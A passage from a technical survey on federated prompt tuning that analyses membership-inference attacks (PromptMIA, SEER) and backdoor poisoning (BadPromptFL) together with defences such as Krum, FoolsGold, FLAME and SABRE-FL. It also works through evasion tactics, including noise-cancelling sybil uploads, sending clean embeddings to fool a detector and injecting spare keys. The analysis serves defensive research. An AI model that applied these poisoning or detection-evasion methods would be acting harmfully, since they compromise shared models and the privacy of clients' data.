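Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, argue that such attacks cannot be both highly effective and stealthy in realistic federations. SEER relies on batch normalisation, which makes the processing of each image depend on the others in its batch. Many modern models no longer use batch normalisation. SEER also works best when a client takes only one training step, because further steps overwrite the server's manipulation.

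Neither limitation protects a prompt pool. The vision transformers that PromptMIA attacked normalise each image separately, and further training cannot hide that a prompt has changed. The selection-count calculation does suggest a comparable trade-off for PromptMIA, but for a different reason.

Wang and Li also propose a short warm-up before normal training. The client takes five steps on 128 random images and measures how abruptly the weights, biases and activations of vulnerable layers change. The warm-up took less than a second. Scores for an honest ResNet-18 stayed below 4,000, while an older attack produced scores near 10¹¹. Wang and Li found that D-SNR stayed close to zero under another attack whose altered weights formed an obvious repeating pattern. In prompt tuning, most of the layers they monitor are frozen, and clients can keep their own copies of those layers. A warm-up on 128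 of 625 images would include the target only about a fifth of the time.

*On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) examines four recent attacks, including SEER, and reports that clients can detect them effectively without changing the training protocol. To detect handcrafted manipulations, the client checks whether neurons in a layer have become too similar or depend on one another. A pool of 20 keys, four of them identical, would fail a similar check because only 17 of the keys are independent. PromptMIA's keys would pass because they are spread out.

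To detect manipulations that the server learns by training, Carletti and colleagues have the client save its own model from the last round it joined and compare the losses of the old and new models on its own images. The warning signs include a much higher maximum loss, many images with unusually high losses, and losses that vary far more than before. The client stops training if enough of these signs, for example two, appear together. In their example, accuracy on the client's data collapsed as soon as the server sent a manipulated model.

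PromptMIA might cause a milder version of this. When the server overwrites four keys, images that used to select those keys lose access to the attached prompts. If images used the 20 keys evenly and at random, 62% of images would lose at least one of their usual prompts. The loss on those images might rise, although the remaining prompts could compensate, and a server could limit the effect by overwriting keys that few images use. Neither team reports a loss comparison on an altered pool.

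### Alternatives to detection

A client can also try to make the attack unreliable without checking whether it is happening. Nguyen and colleagues tested or discussed several such defences and consider none adequate.

#### Noise

Adding random noise to an image changes its query, so the target may no longer select all four injected keys. The privacy budget ε sets the amount of noise, with smaller values meaning more noise and stronger privacy. The cost in accuracy with ViT-B/32 was high:

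| Test accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 95 | 78 | 86 | 76 |
| ε = 8 | 90 | 62 | 79 | 64 |
| ε = 5 | 88 | 59 | 76 | 59 |
| ε = 3 | 85 | 50 | 72 | 55 |

At ε = 3, the attack became noticeably less successful on CIFAR-100 with large batches. At the two weaker settings, it still had a moderate to high success rate on three of the four benchmarks, so even a client that lost 16 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 was poorly protected.

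The noise does push the server toward injecting keys that are easier to detect. Nguyen and colleagues found that, with noise, the attack works better if the injected keys' similarity to the target exceeds that of the closest honest key by at least 0.2 instead of 0.02. In the example with an honest similarity of 0.60, this puts the injected keys at 0.80 or more. Keys that close to the target are also closer to one another, so the mutual-similarity test has a better chance of finding them. Nobody has measured whether combining a small amount of noise with that test works better than using either alone.

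Another option is differentially private training (DPSGD), which limits the size of each image's gradient and then adds noise. Nguyen and colleagues dismissed it without testing it, arguing that it hides the content of an update but not which prompts the client selected. That is true if the client adds noise only to the selected prompts, but standard DPSGD adds noise to every trainable parameter, even those with a gradient of zero. If a client applied it to the whole pool, all 20 prompts would change, and the server would have to separate real changes from noise by their size. How well this would hide the selection is an open question.

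#### Random selection, shuffled indices and large batches

With prompt dropout, the client randomly ignores some prompts during selection, so the target may miss one of the four injected keys. The attack's success rate fell but stayed above 75%, which corresponds to an advantage of more than 50%.

How often the client redraws which prompts to ignore could matter a great deal. Suppose the client ignores each prompt with probability 0.2. Then the target selects all four injected keys on 41% of passes through the data. If the client redraws on every pass, the chance that the target has selected each of the four at least once reaches 97% after three passes. Drawing once per round would keep the chance at 41%, although a server could respond by accepting fewer than four changed prompts as evidence.

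Shuffling the prompts before uploading them does not help, because the server still has the pool it sent out and can search the upload for an exact copy of each injected prompt. If it finds none of them, the client has changed all four.

Very large batches don't prevent the attack either. It still worked in tests with 1,024 images per batch, which is more images than the average client has in the CIFAR experiments.

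#### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation looks more promising than Nguyen and colleagues suggest. If the server sees only the sum of ten uploads, it can at best learn that someone in the group has the target. The other clients' images also cause more false positives. With λ = 0.4 per client, the server's advantage is 99% when it sees each upload separately. When it sees only the sum for ten clients, λ is 4 and the advantage falls to 7%.

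They object that existing protocols compute weighted averages, whereas PFPT has to match individual prompts before merging them. A federation could instead use plain averaging with prompt selection. In four of the tests by Weng and colleagues, this would have lowered accuracy by between 1 and 4.5 percentage points, a much smaller drop than with the strictest input noise.

The more serious weakness of secure aggregation, which Pasquini and colleagues exploited, is that a server may be able to isolate one client's contribution to the sum by sending different pools to different clients. Comparing pools between clients would expose this and so complements secure aggregation, which hides who changed the injected prompts.

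The same secrecy prevents an honest server from inspecting uploads. If one of ten clients sends a poisoned key, the server receives only the sum of all ten clients' keys. It cannot measure the angle between two clients' updates, cluster the updates or exclude one, as *ASMR* and *STAR-FL* require. Some newer secure aggregation protocols also protect against malicious updates, but an ordinary outlier detector needs access to each client's keys separately.

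## Detection by the server when clients are dishonest

An honest server that receives each client's upload separately can look for dishonest clients. It has every participant's keys and prompts as well as the pool it sent out, so it can calculate how far each client moved each key and keep a record of these changes across rounds. *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (2025) sets out the usual limits on the server, which has the global model and the clients' updates but not their data or the number of malicious clients. In the PromptMIA experiments, the server's record of a client would cover only 7.5 of the 60 rounds on average.

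Researchers have tested the main server-side defences on updates to whole models and on shared prompts. None of the experiments described here examines keys.

### Nearest neighbours and trimming

Plain averaging gives no protection against a client that can upload anything. If nine honest changes add up to s, an attacker can make the average of all ten equal g by uploading 10g − s. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that no fixed weighting of the uploads tolerates even one such client.

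Their alternative, Krum, picks the upload that lies closest to its neighbours. For n uploads, of which at most f are malicious, upload xᵢ gets the score

score(i) = Σ over the n − f − 2 uploads xⱼ nearest to xᵢ of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²

In Krum, the server uses the upload with the lowest score and ignores the others. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring uploads. Krum's guarantee requires n > 2f + 2, where n is the number of uploads and f is the number of malicious ones, so with ten uploads it holds for at most three malicious ones.

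*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a slightly adapted version of Krum and proves a bound on its error. The squared distance between Krum's choice and the average honest upload is at most κ times the average squared distance of the honest uploads from that same average, where

κ = 6 · (1 + f / (n − 2f))

With two malicious uploads out of ten, κ is 8. The bound grows with the disagreement among honest clients, so it is weakest on non-IID data.

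Trimming works on one coordinate at a time. The server sorts the n values that clients uploaded for a coordinate, drops a share β at each end and averages the rest. *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee* (2021) writes the result for coordinate k as

g_k = 1 / ((1 − 2β)n) · Σ of the values that remain

Suppose ten clients upload 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 5 and 5. Their plain average is 1.18. With β = 0.2, the server drops the two lowest and two highest values, and the average falls to 0.27. The coordinate-wise median keeps only the middle of the sorted list.

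*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) shows that training with the trimmed mean has an error of order α/√n + 1/√(nm), up to logarithmic factors, where m is the number of machines, n is the number of data points on each, and α is the fraction of machines that are malicious. No method can achieve a better order. The median adds a term of order 1/n but needs weaker assumptions. Neither rule removes an attacker whose values stay within the range of the honest machines' values.

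### Similarity as evidence of collusion or honesty

FoolsGold treats close agreement between clients as a sign of collusion. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) designed it in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* to defend against sybils, false clients controlled by a single attacker. They reasoned that sybils send similar updates because they share a goal, while honest clients send different ones because their data differ.

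The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds to get a history Hᵢ. It then computes the weight of client i's upload in five steps:

1. It computes the cosine similarity sᵢⱼ between every two histories and notes each client's highest value, vᵢ.
2. If vⱼ is greater than vᵢ, it multiplies sᵢⱼ by vᵢ/vⱼ. This "pardoning" protects an honest client that happens to resemble a sybil.
3. It sets aᵢ = 1 − (the highest remaining sᵢⱼ).
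4. It divides every aᵢ by the largest one, so that at least one client gets the value 1.
5. It computes ln(aᵢ / (1 − aᵢ)) + 0.5 and cuts the result off at 0 and 1.

The last step gives a client no weight if its rescaled value is below about 0.38 and full weight if it is above 0.62.

In one of Fung and colleagues' experiments without a defence, ten honest clients each held the images of one handwritten digit. Adding one malicious client that labelled 1s as 7s made the final model misread 36% of 1s, and adding two made it misread 96%. FoolsGold prevented the attack even when 990 sybils joined the ten honest clients. It did worst against a single attacker, because it detects attackers by the similarity of their uploads. Two sybils can also avoid detection by uploading a + z and a − z, where a is the malicious update and z is noise. The noise cancels in the sum, but if z is perpendicular to a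 and equally long, the two uploads have a similarity of 0.

*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious and treats agreement as a sign of honesty. The server computes the cosine distance 1 − cos(Wᵢ, Wⱼ) between every two uploaded models and runs HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of n/2 + 1. A cluster must therefore contain a majority of the uploads, and the server discards every upload outside it.

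The server then limits how far each remaining upload can move the model. If G is the previous global model and eᵢ = ‖Wᵢ − G‖, the limit S is the median of all n values of eᵢ. Each accepted upload becomes

G + (Wᵢ − G) · min(1, S/eᵢ)

Finally, the server averages these and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of λS to every coordinate. The noise is meant to erase whatever remains of a backdoor, and the formula for it comes from differential privacy:

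λ = (1/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues justify the noise with a proof for linear models and experiments on neural networks. They acknowledge that the clustering cannot find every backdoored model, because an attacker can make an upload arbitrarily similar to honest ones. They therefore use it only to find uploads that point in a clearly different direction.

### Four near-identical keys

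Suppose ten clients, four of them malicious, each upload a new version of the key at position 7. The server subtracts the old key from each upload to get ten changes. To keep the arithmetic simple, all the changes have length one and each client's history is this one round. The malicious changes have a similarity of 0.98 to one another.

In the first case, the honest clients have similar data, and their changes have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.1 to the malicious changes. In the second case, the honest clients have different data. Two of their changes have a similarity of 0.4 to the malicious changes, and every other pair that includes an honest change has a similarity of 0.1.

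| Rule | Similar honest changes | Different honest changes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Malicious share 40% | Malicious share 40% |
| Krum, f = 3 | Picks an honest change | Picks a malicious change |
| FoolsGold | Malicious share 0% | Malicious share 0% |
| FLAME | Malicious share 0% | Malicious share 67% |

In the second case, a malicious change has a Krum score of 3 × 0.04 + 2 × 1.2 = 2.52, while the best honest score is 6.6. Krum's guarantee allows at most three attackers out of ten, and here there are four. FLAME also fails, even though its assumption of an honest majority holds. It requires a cluster of at least six, and the densest one contains the four malicious changes and the two honest ones nearest to them, so the server discards the other four honest changes. This result assumes that HDBSCAN uses plain cosine distances and is allowed to return a single cluster.

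FoolsGold gives the malicious changes no weight in either case. It would also give no weight to changes from four honest hospitals whose patients have the same disease, whereas FLAME would keep those changes.

Neither rule would detect a single client that places four similar keys at different positions in its upload, because both rules compare clients with one another. The server would have to run the mutual-similarity test on each uploaded pool to catch this.

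### The rules on whole models

In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 defences against 15 attacks under common conditions. The figures below are for small image classifiers trained on handwritten digits, averaged over seven data-poisoning attacks (mostly backdoors) and two training algorithms. The non-IID data come from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.5.

| Defence | Attack success, IID | Attack success, non-IID | Clean accuracy, IID | Clean accuracy, non-IID |
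|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 84% | 69% | 90% | 89% |
| Krum | 16% | 42% | 96% | 81% |
| Trimmed mean | 79% | 60% | 90% | 88% |
| FoolsGold | 67% | 29% | 56% | 44% |
| FLAME | 9% | 35% | 98% | 93% |

Krum and FLAME, which favour updates that resemble one another, did much worse when clients' data differed (non-IID data). FoolsGold stopped more attacks on non-IID data, as expected from its design, but its clean accuracy was poor throughout. Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for non-IID data.

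Fung and colleagues had found the same weakness in Multi-Krum. It removed honest clients when their updates varied more than the sybils' updates, even though the server knew the exact number of attackers.

### SABRE-FL

*SABRE-FL* (ICLR 2026) evaluates clients by their images' features instead of their prompts. The experiments use CLIP with one shared prompt and no keys. A quarter of the clients are malicious. They add a faint noise pattern to some of their training images and relabel these as the target class.

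Before the federation starts, the server adds such patterns to images from Caltech-101, a public set of object photographs. CLIP's frozen image encoder converts each clean or altered image into an embedding of 512 numbers. The server then trains a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to distinguish the embeddings of clean images from those of altered ones. On five image sets not used in training, its accuracy was above 90%.

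During the federation, each client sends the server embeddings of its training images along with its prompt. The detector D returns 1 for an embedding that looks poisoned and 0 otherwise, and client k gets the average over its n_k embeddings:

S_k = (1/n_k) · Σ D(z)

The server removes the m clients with the highest scores, where m is the assumed number of attackers. This avoids choosing a threshold, but the server removes m clients in every round, whether or not anyone is attacking.

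The method was compared with four existing defences, including norm bounding, which only shortens large updates. Backdoor accuracy is the share of trigger-bearing images that the model assigns to the attacker's class, so lower is better.

| Image set | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, SABRE-FL | Backdoor, no defence | Trimmed mean | Median | Norm bounding | FLAME | SABRE-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
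| Flowers | 77.9 | 76.6 | 41.7 | 12.3 | 10.4 | 22.0 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| Pets | 94.2 | 94.5 | 16.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 22.5 | 7.8 | 4.4 |
| Textures (DTD) | 65.6 | 64.9 | 34.8 | 31.0 | 28.1 | 37.5 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| Aircraft | 32.8 | 32.1 | 93.9 | 83.1 | 79.4 | 86.2 | 16.4 | 7.6 |
| Food | 90.0 | 90.6 | 20.6 | 6.4 | 5.5 | 17.2 | 3.2 | 1.9 |

SABRE-FL had the lowest backdoor accuracy on all five datasets and changed clean accuracy by less than 1.5 points. Its backdoor accuracy was 9 points lower than FLAME's on the aircraft images and between 1 and 4 points lower on the others.

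With 32 clients, the detector reduced backdoor accuracy from 89.9% to 24.7% on aircraft and from 46.8% to 14.1% on textures. In another test, some attackers were deliberately left in the federation. With two left in, clean and backdoor accuracy on pets and textures were exactly the same as in the 32-client test, which suggests that the detector had missed two of that test's eight attackers on both datasets.

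The defence was unreliable on strongly non-IID data. At α = 0.1, backdoor accuracy on aircraft was 89.6% with the defence and 81.3% without it. On food images, the defence reduced it only from 56.7% to 37.3%. Backdoor accuracy did not rise steadily as the data became more uneven. On aircraft, it was 0.1% with the defence at α = 0.9, 33.0% at 0.7, 4.4% at 0.5 and 83.9% at 0.3.

#### The cost of sending embeddings

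*SABRE-FL* defends sharing embeddings on the grounds that the server never receives raw images, labels or gradients. It argues that a frozen, general-purpose encoder keeps few of the details needed to reconstruct an image, and describes the design as a trade-off between privacy and usefulness.

However, membership inference doesn't require reconstruction. A server with a copy of a patient's scan can compute its embedding and check whether a client has sent the same vector. The vectors will match if the client used the same scan unaltered. A server that can do this would not need PromptMIA. The defence therefore suits a federation whose clients trust the server but not one another.

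The scoring rule also assumes that clients send honest embeddings. A malicious client could train its prompt on triggered images but send embeddings of clean ones, and the server could not detect this from the embeddings alone. The published tests don't include this evasion.

### Existing defences against BadPromptFL

In BadPromptFL, malicious clients train a trigger and a shared CLIP prompt together. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack against four defences, on five image sets and two versions of CLIP, with non-IID clients. "Multi Metric" looks for anomalies in both the length and the direction of updates. The results for the vision-transformer version are below, with clean accuracy before the slash and the attack's success rate after it:

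| Defence | Caltech-101 | Flowers | EuroSAT | UCF101 | DTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 92.9 / – | 71.3 / – | 47.5 / – | 66.8 / – | 43.1 / – |
| Plain averaging | 95.2 / 92.0 | 94.8 / 95.5 | 75.2 / 99.5 | 77.6 / 95.4 | 65.4 / 71.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 95.1 / 92.0 | 93.7 / 94.1 | 77.4 / 93.3 | 78.1 / 97.1 | 64.8 / 83.4 |
| Differential privacy | 91.6 / 44.3 | 65.1 / 70.7 | 39.7 / 89.4 | 66.1 / 78.3 | 39.8 / 38.7 |
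| FoolsGold | 90.6 / 69.0 | 57.3 / 4.4 | 42.1 / 35.1 | 52.5 / 6.7 | 43.8 / 57.9 |
| Multi Metric | 93.8 / 5.2 | 92.5 / 87.8 | 76.8 / 6.2 | 77.3 / 42.6 | 66.4 / 2.1 |

Multi-Krum barely helped, as the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time in all ten combinations of image set and model. With FoolsGold, the attack succeeded only 4.4% of the time on flowers and 6.7% on UCF101, a set of human actions, but clean accuracy in both tests was about 14 points below that of untuned CLIP. Differential privacy also left clean accuracy below the untuned level on all five sets.

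Multi Metric kept clean accuracy high and stopped most of the attack on three sets. These results did not carry over to the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, where the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on four sets and 53% on the fifth.

FoolsGold's rescaling step may explain the loss of clean accuracy. If all clients start from the same prompt and train it for similar purposes, even honest clients' histories can be very similar. A client whose highest similarity is 0.90 gets a value of 1 − 0.90 = 0.10, and one at 0.97 gets 0.03. After rescaling, these become 1 and 0.3, so the first client gets full weight and the second gets none. Zhang and colleagues don't report the similarities needed to check this explanation.

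Zhai and colleagues show that uploads can look ordinary while the backdoor works, so screening uploads alone is not enough.

### Applying these defences to keys

#### Keys that few clients change

A client that trains a whole model changes most of its weights, but a client in a keyed pool changes only the keys that its data select. If two of ten clients change a key and the other eight return it as it was, the defences above leave the key unchanged when the server applies them to that key alone. The median change is zero, and so is the trimmed mean with β = 0.2, because the six remaining values are all zeros. Krum picks one of the eight identical uploads. FLAME's limit S is the median length of the changes, which is also zero, so the server would shorten every change to zero. This would stop an attacker from moving the key, but it would also prevent honest clients with rare data from training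 it.

The server could instead compare only the clients that changed the key, but an attacker could then choose a key that hardly anyone uses. If no other client changes that key, the server has nothing to compare the attacker's change with. A keyed pool therefore needs an honest majority among the clients that change each key, rather than the honest majority among all clients that Krum and FLAME assume.

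Judging whole pools at once avoids the zeros, but it hides a change to one key among changes to the other 19. It could also cause FoolsGold to treat clients with similar data as colluders, because those clients select the same keys.

#### Similar changes from honest clients

Honest clients are more likely to send similar updates for keys than for model weights, because a frozen model computes the queries. Two clients with pictures of cats have similar queries, which move the cat key in nearly the same direction. FoolsGold, which penalises clients for sending similar updates, would therefore tend to penalise honest clients that share a class. FLAME's assumption that honest updates are similar fits such a key better, but fails when clients use the same position in the pool for different classes.

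The server should also compare the changes to keys rather than whole keys. Under the PromptMIA training settings, honest training moves a key by at most about 0.055 per round. If the key has length one, any two honest versions therefore have a similarity above 0.99, whatever data the clients hold. The original FLAME compares whole uploaded models, so applying its formula to keys would hide most of the differences between honest clients.

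#### Length and direction

A malicious client can skew the server's average by uploading a long key, even though a key's length has no effect on selection. Suppose nine clients upload the key (1, 0) and a malicious one uploads (0, 9). The average is (0.9, 0.9), which points 45 degrees away from the honest key. If the server first scales every key to length one, the average is only about 6 degrees away. A defence that measures only cosine similarity would not detect the extra length.

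Limiting each client's change is probably the part of FLAME that suits keys best. The server can shorten any change longer than honest training could produce. With a limit of 0.055 and ten equally weighted clients, one malicious client can shift the average by at most 0.0055 per round. Over 7.5 rounds, this could turn a key of length one by about 2 degrees. If 20 of the 80 clients were malicious and always pushed in the same direction, they could turn it by up to 56 degrees over 60 rounds, provided no honest client pulled it back.

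Norm bounding did badly in *SABRE-FL*'s tests, but the attackers there needed to change a prompt only slightly. An attacker who wants a key to attract distant inputs has to move it a long way, but a small turn may be enough if the key already ranks fifth for the chosen inputs.

Keys can also tolerate more noise per coordinate because they are small. The total length of FLAME's noise is about λS√d for d parameters. The noise is as long as a typical client's change when λ is 0.036 for one key with 768 numbers, compared with 0.0003 for a model with 11 million weights. Relative to the typical change, a server could therefore add over 100 times as much noise per coordinate to a key before the noise outweighs that change.

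#### Keys in a different order

All these rules assume that a given position refers to the same pool entry in every upload. If clients shuffle their pools for privacy, the server has to match the keys before comparing them. This is easy within one round, because an honest key moves much less than the distance between two unrelated keys. When the server reorders the keys, it must keep each prompt with its key.

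A malicious client could swap two keys and leave their prompts in place. The set of 20 keys would be unchanged, so a detector that ignores their order would find nothing, but inputs would reach the wrong prompts. If the server forbids shuffling and compares the key at each position with the one it sent out, the swap shows up as two keys that have moved very far.

#### A possible detector without embeddings

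SABRE-FL's idea may be easier to apply to a keyed pool than to the shared prompt it was built for. Because keys lie in the same space as queries, a server could train a detector on clean and triggered queries from public images and run it directly on the uploaded keys, without asking clients for embeddings. If a malicious client uploaded a clean key in place of a poisoned one to pass the detector, the poisoned key would not enter the pool.

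The detector would work only if triggered images had noticeably moved the key. If thousands of clean images and only a few triggered ones select a key, its position will mostly reflect the clean images. Detection is more likely when the trigger steers images to a key that clean images seldom select, as in the continual-learning attack where triggered images tended to select prompt 2. Nobody has tested such a detector, and it would not find a poisoned prompt attached to a key that has not been manipulated.

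## False flags and missed attacks

Whoever runs a detector has to decide how suspicious a key must look before the detector flags it. A lower threshold catches more injected keys but also flags more honest ones.

### What each error costs

Removing an honest key takes its prompt away from the inputs that used it. If each input selects 4 of 20 keys and all keys are equally popular, removing one key forces 20% of inputs to fall back on their fifth choice. Removing six keys, or 30% of the pool, affects 79% of inputs. If the server deletes a key, every client loses it, but a client that only ignores the key for one round can use it again later.

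A missed attack is harder to undo than a false flag. Once an attack reveals to a server's operator that a patient's scan is in a clinic's data, nobody can reverse the disclosure. The server may be able to remove a backdoor through further training, but someone has to notice it first, and until then it affects every client that uses the poisoned prompt.

To see the trade-off in numbers, suppose that a detector's scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for honest keys and on 2 for injected ones (the figures are invented):

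| Threshold | Honest keys flagged | Injected keys missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 26% | 9% |
| 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| 1.80 | 3.6% | 42% |
| 2.80 | 0.26% | 79% |

A defender who can put a price on both errors can calculate the best threshold. Let π be the share of injected keys among all the keys the detector sees. The expected cost is lowest if the detector flags a key whenever

(density of its score among injected keys) / (density among honest keys) > (cost of a false flag / cost of a miss) · (1 − π) / π

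If an attacker injects 4 of the 20 keys in one of every 100 pools, π is 0.2% and the last factor is 499. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false flag, a key should be flagged only when its score is at least about five times as likely for an injected key as for an honest one, so the threshold is 1.80. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful, the threshold drops to 0.65. Treating every key separately is a simplification, because catching one key of an attack can make the others harmless.

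### How often an alarm is right

A client that raises an alarm whenever the detector flags at least one key has 20 chances of a false alarm in every clean pool. If the detector flags each honest key with probability f, independently of the others, the share of clean pools that raise an alarm is

1 − (1 − f)^20

At the false-flag rate of about 30% implied by the Isolation Forest results, 99.9% of clean pools raise an alarm, so an alarm is almost no evidence of an attack. If 1 pool in 100 contains an attack and the detector always catches it, the chance that an alarm is genuine is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.999), or about 1%, the same as before the test.

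| Honest keys flagged | Clean pools that raise an alarm | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.9% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 64% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 18% | 5.3% |
| 0.26% | 5% | 17% |
| 0.05% | 1% | 50% |

To hold false alarms to 5% of clean pools, the detector can flag only about 0.26% of honest keys. Even then, five alarms in six are false if we assume that one pool in 100 is attacked. The real rate may well be lower, since *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks on real federated learning systems as infrequent.

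Independence is also an assumption, and it may not hold, because honest keys that training has pulled towards the same inputs tend to get similar scores. If false flags cluster in a few pools, fewer pools raise an alarm. With 20 keys per pool and a false-flag rate of f per key, the share of clean pools that raise an alarm is between f and 20f however the flags are correlated, so a rate of 0.25% per key always meets the 5% target.

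False alarms also build up over time. An average client in the PromptMIA experiments joins 7.5 rounds, so a 5% chance of a false alarm per round gives a 32% chance of at least one, if the rounds are independent. In practice, honest keys change slowly, so a detector that flags a key in one round will probably flag it again the next time.

### How many clean keys a threshold needs

A defender can set the threshold by scoring keys from federations known to be honest. If the threshold is the highest score among n honest keys, a new honest key exceeds it with probability 1/(n + 1), provided all the scores come from the same distribution. Reducing this probability to 0.26% therefore takes about 390 honest keys, or 20 pools.

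That is the minimum, because the rate is right only on average. A calibration sample that happens to contain no extreme keys would set the threshold too low. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 0.26%, the defender needs to test about 1,170 clean keys and see no flags. Estimating the rate to within about 30% takes around 3,900 keys, enough to expect ten flags.

These counts assume independent keys. Sixty rounds of one training run contain 1,200 keys, but most are near-copies of keys from the round before, so the defender needs separate runs. Calibrating on whole pools is simpler. The defender records the most suspicious score in each of 19 clean pools and raises an alarm only if a new pool's most suspicious score exceeds all 19. By symmetry, a new clean pool triggers a false alarm with probability 1/20, however strongly its keys depend on one another.

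The clean pools must also resemble the pool under test, because a threshold can carry over poorly from one federation to another. In Nguyen and colleagues' detailed results, Isolation Forest with the frozen model DeiT had a precision of 0.374 on the four-set mixture and 0.144 on TinyImageNet. If half the pools contained an attack, it flagged 19% of honest keys on the mixture and 66% on TinyImageNet.

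### Catching a key and stopping an attack

PromptMIA's server checks for changes in all four injected prompts, so a client that ignores even one of their keys for the whole round defeats the attack. A detector that catches each injected key independently with probability 0.5 stops 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, of attempts.

This figure is probably too optimistic, because the four keys have the same target and the same length. If the detector catches one, it is likely to catch the others. If it always catches all four or none, it stops only half of the attacks.

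The server can also relax its rule. The table below assumes that the detector catches each injected key independently, with 50% recall, and that an average of 0.5 other inputs select each injected key. Without a detector, the original rule would give the server an advantage of 98%.

| Changed prompts required | Server says yes, target present | Server says yes, target absent | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
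| 4 | 6% | 0.1% | 6% |
| 3 | 31% | 3% | 29% |
| 2 | 69% | 18% | 51% |
| 1 | 94% | 58% | 35% |

A server that knows about the detector would ask for two changed prompts and keep about half of its advantage. It could also inject spare keys. If it places eight keys closer to the target than any honest key, at least four survive the detector 64% of the time, in which case the target selects four of them. Spare keys increase the share of injected keys in the pool and create more ways for other inputs to cause a false accusation.

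Repeated attempts also help the attacker. Even if the detector stops 94% of attempts, there is a 38% probability that at least one gets through in 7.5 rounds, assuming the rounds are independent.

By contrast, a backdoor may succeed even if the defence misses only one malicious client. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared defences for ordinary federated models, not prompt pools. It gave Multi-Krum the exact number of malicious uploads in each round, and Multi-Krum caught 82% to 85% of them. This reduced the success rate of a fixed-trigger attack from 58% to 12%, but the backdoor from IBA, an attack that optimises its trigger, still worked on every triggered image. This is partly because an optimised trigger can fool a clean model. IBA's trigger worked on up to 60% of test images before the attacker had poisoned anything.

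### Which honest clients get flagged

In a pool of 20 keys, a false-flag rate of 5% can mean that the detector occasionally flags each key, or that it flags the same key every time. If that key serves a rare disease, the false flags all affect one hospital's patients, even though the average rate looks acceptable.

Research on whole-model updates suggests that errors fall unevenly across clients. *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that an honest client with only a few classes produces updates that point in a different direction. Krum may then switch between groups of honest clients, or choose an attacker whose update lies between them.

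#### Precision and recall on non-IID data

Dao and colleagues measured detection directly on CIFAR-10, with non-IID data (α = 0.5), 100 clients and 10 of them malicious. The server drew 10 clients at random in each round. DeepSight looks for differences in the models' structure and outputs, BackdoorIndicator uses data unlike the training data, and FLDetector relies on clients' past updates. The results are for the fixed trigger:

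| Defence | Precision | Recall | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 58% |
| FLAME | 4% | 12% | 84% |
| DeepSight | 7% | 10% | 68% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 11% | 67% | 82% |
| FLDetector | 40% | 20% | 52% |
| Multi-Krum, told the number of attackers | 83% | 83% | 12% |

Flagging clients at random would give a precision of at least 10%, the share of malicious clients in the federation. FLAME's precision was 4%, so it flagged honest clients at a rate at least two and a half times that of malicious ones. This may explain why the attack did better with FLAME than with no defence. If one of ten uploads is malicious and the server discards four honest ones, the attacker's share of the average rises from 10% to 17%.

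In a different test, the attackers split the trigger between them. BackdoorIndicator caught every malicious client, but only 14% of the clients it flagged were malicious. If 10% of all clients were malicious, it would have flagged about 70% of the honest ones.

Dao and colleagues conclude that FLDetector harms the model by filtering out too many honest clients. Its precision and recall were exactly 40% and 20% against all five attacks, which would fit a detector that flagged five clients once, two of them malicious. That would mean it excluded only three honest clients, but if the exclusion was permanent, the model would have lost their data for the rest of training.

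FLAME did much better in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, where every client took part in every round and the results were measured on handwritten digits. This difference is a reason not to apply a false-flag rate from one setting to another, especially from whole models to keys.

#### The worst-off client

*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) studies federated learning without a server, where each client filters the models it receives from its neighbours. It reports the lowest accuracy among honest clients, because an average can hide harm to some of them. The results below are for traffic signs under Neurotoxin, a backdoor attack that changes weights honest clients seldom update. The attack success reported is the highest at any honest client.

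| Defence | Lowest accuracy, IID | Lowest accuracy, non-IID | Attack success, IID | Attack success, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 94% | 94% | 11% | 12% |
| Multi-Krum | 93% | 90% | 6% | 77% |
| FLAME | 93% | 93% | 11% | 6% |
| UBAR | 93% | 80% | 5% | 7% |

UBAR, which filters neighbours by distance and loss, stopped most of the attack in both cases. On non-IID data, however, its least accurate client scored 13 points below FLAME's, and UBAR gave no better protection. On data from smartphone motion sensors, the lowest accuracy fell to 76%, which Bouchiha and colleagues attribute to UBAR's many false positives, and the attack still partly succeeded.

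A defence called ABALANCE uses an adaptive threshold, which each client bases on the median distance of the models it receives and tightens as training goes on. Honest models differ most early in training, so a fixed threshold would reject many of them then. On the same non-IID traffic signs, ABALANCE's lowest accuracy was 93% and the attack succeeded 10% of the time. But ABALANCE and every other defence in the comparison failed against IBA on CIFAR-10.

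#### Accuracy without an attack

Some defences discard honest work by design. In Han and colleagues' experiments, Multi-Krum kept 5 of 10 models in every round, so it discarded the work of at least half of the clients even when nobody was attacking. SABRE-FL likewise removes a fixed number of clients each round.

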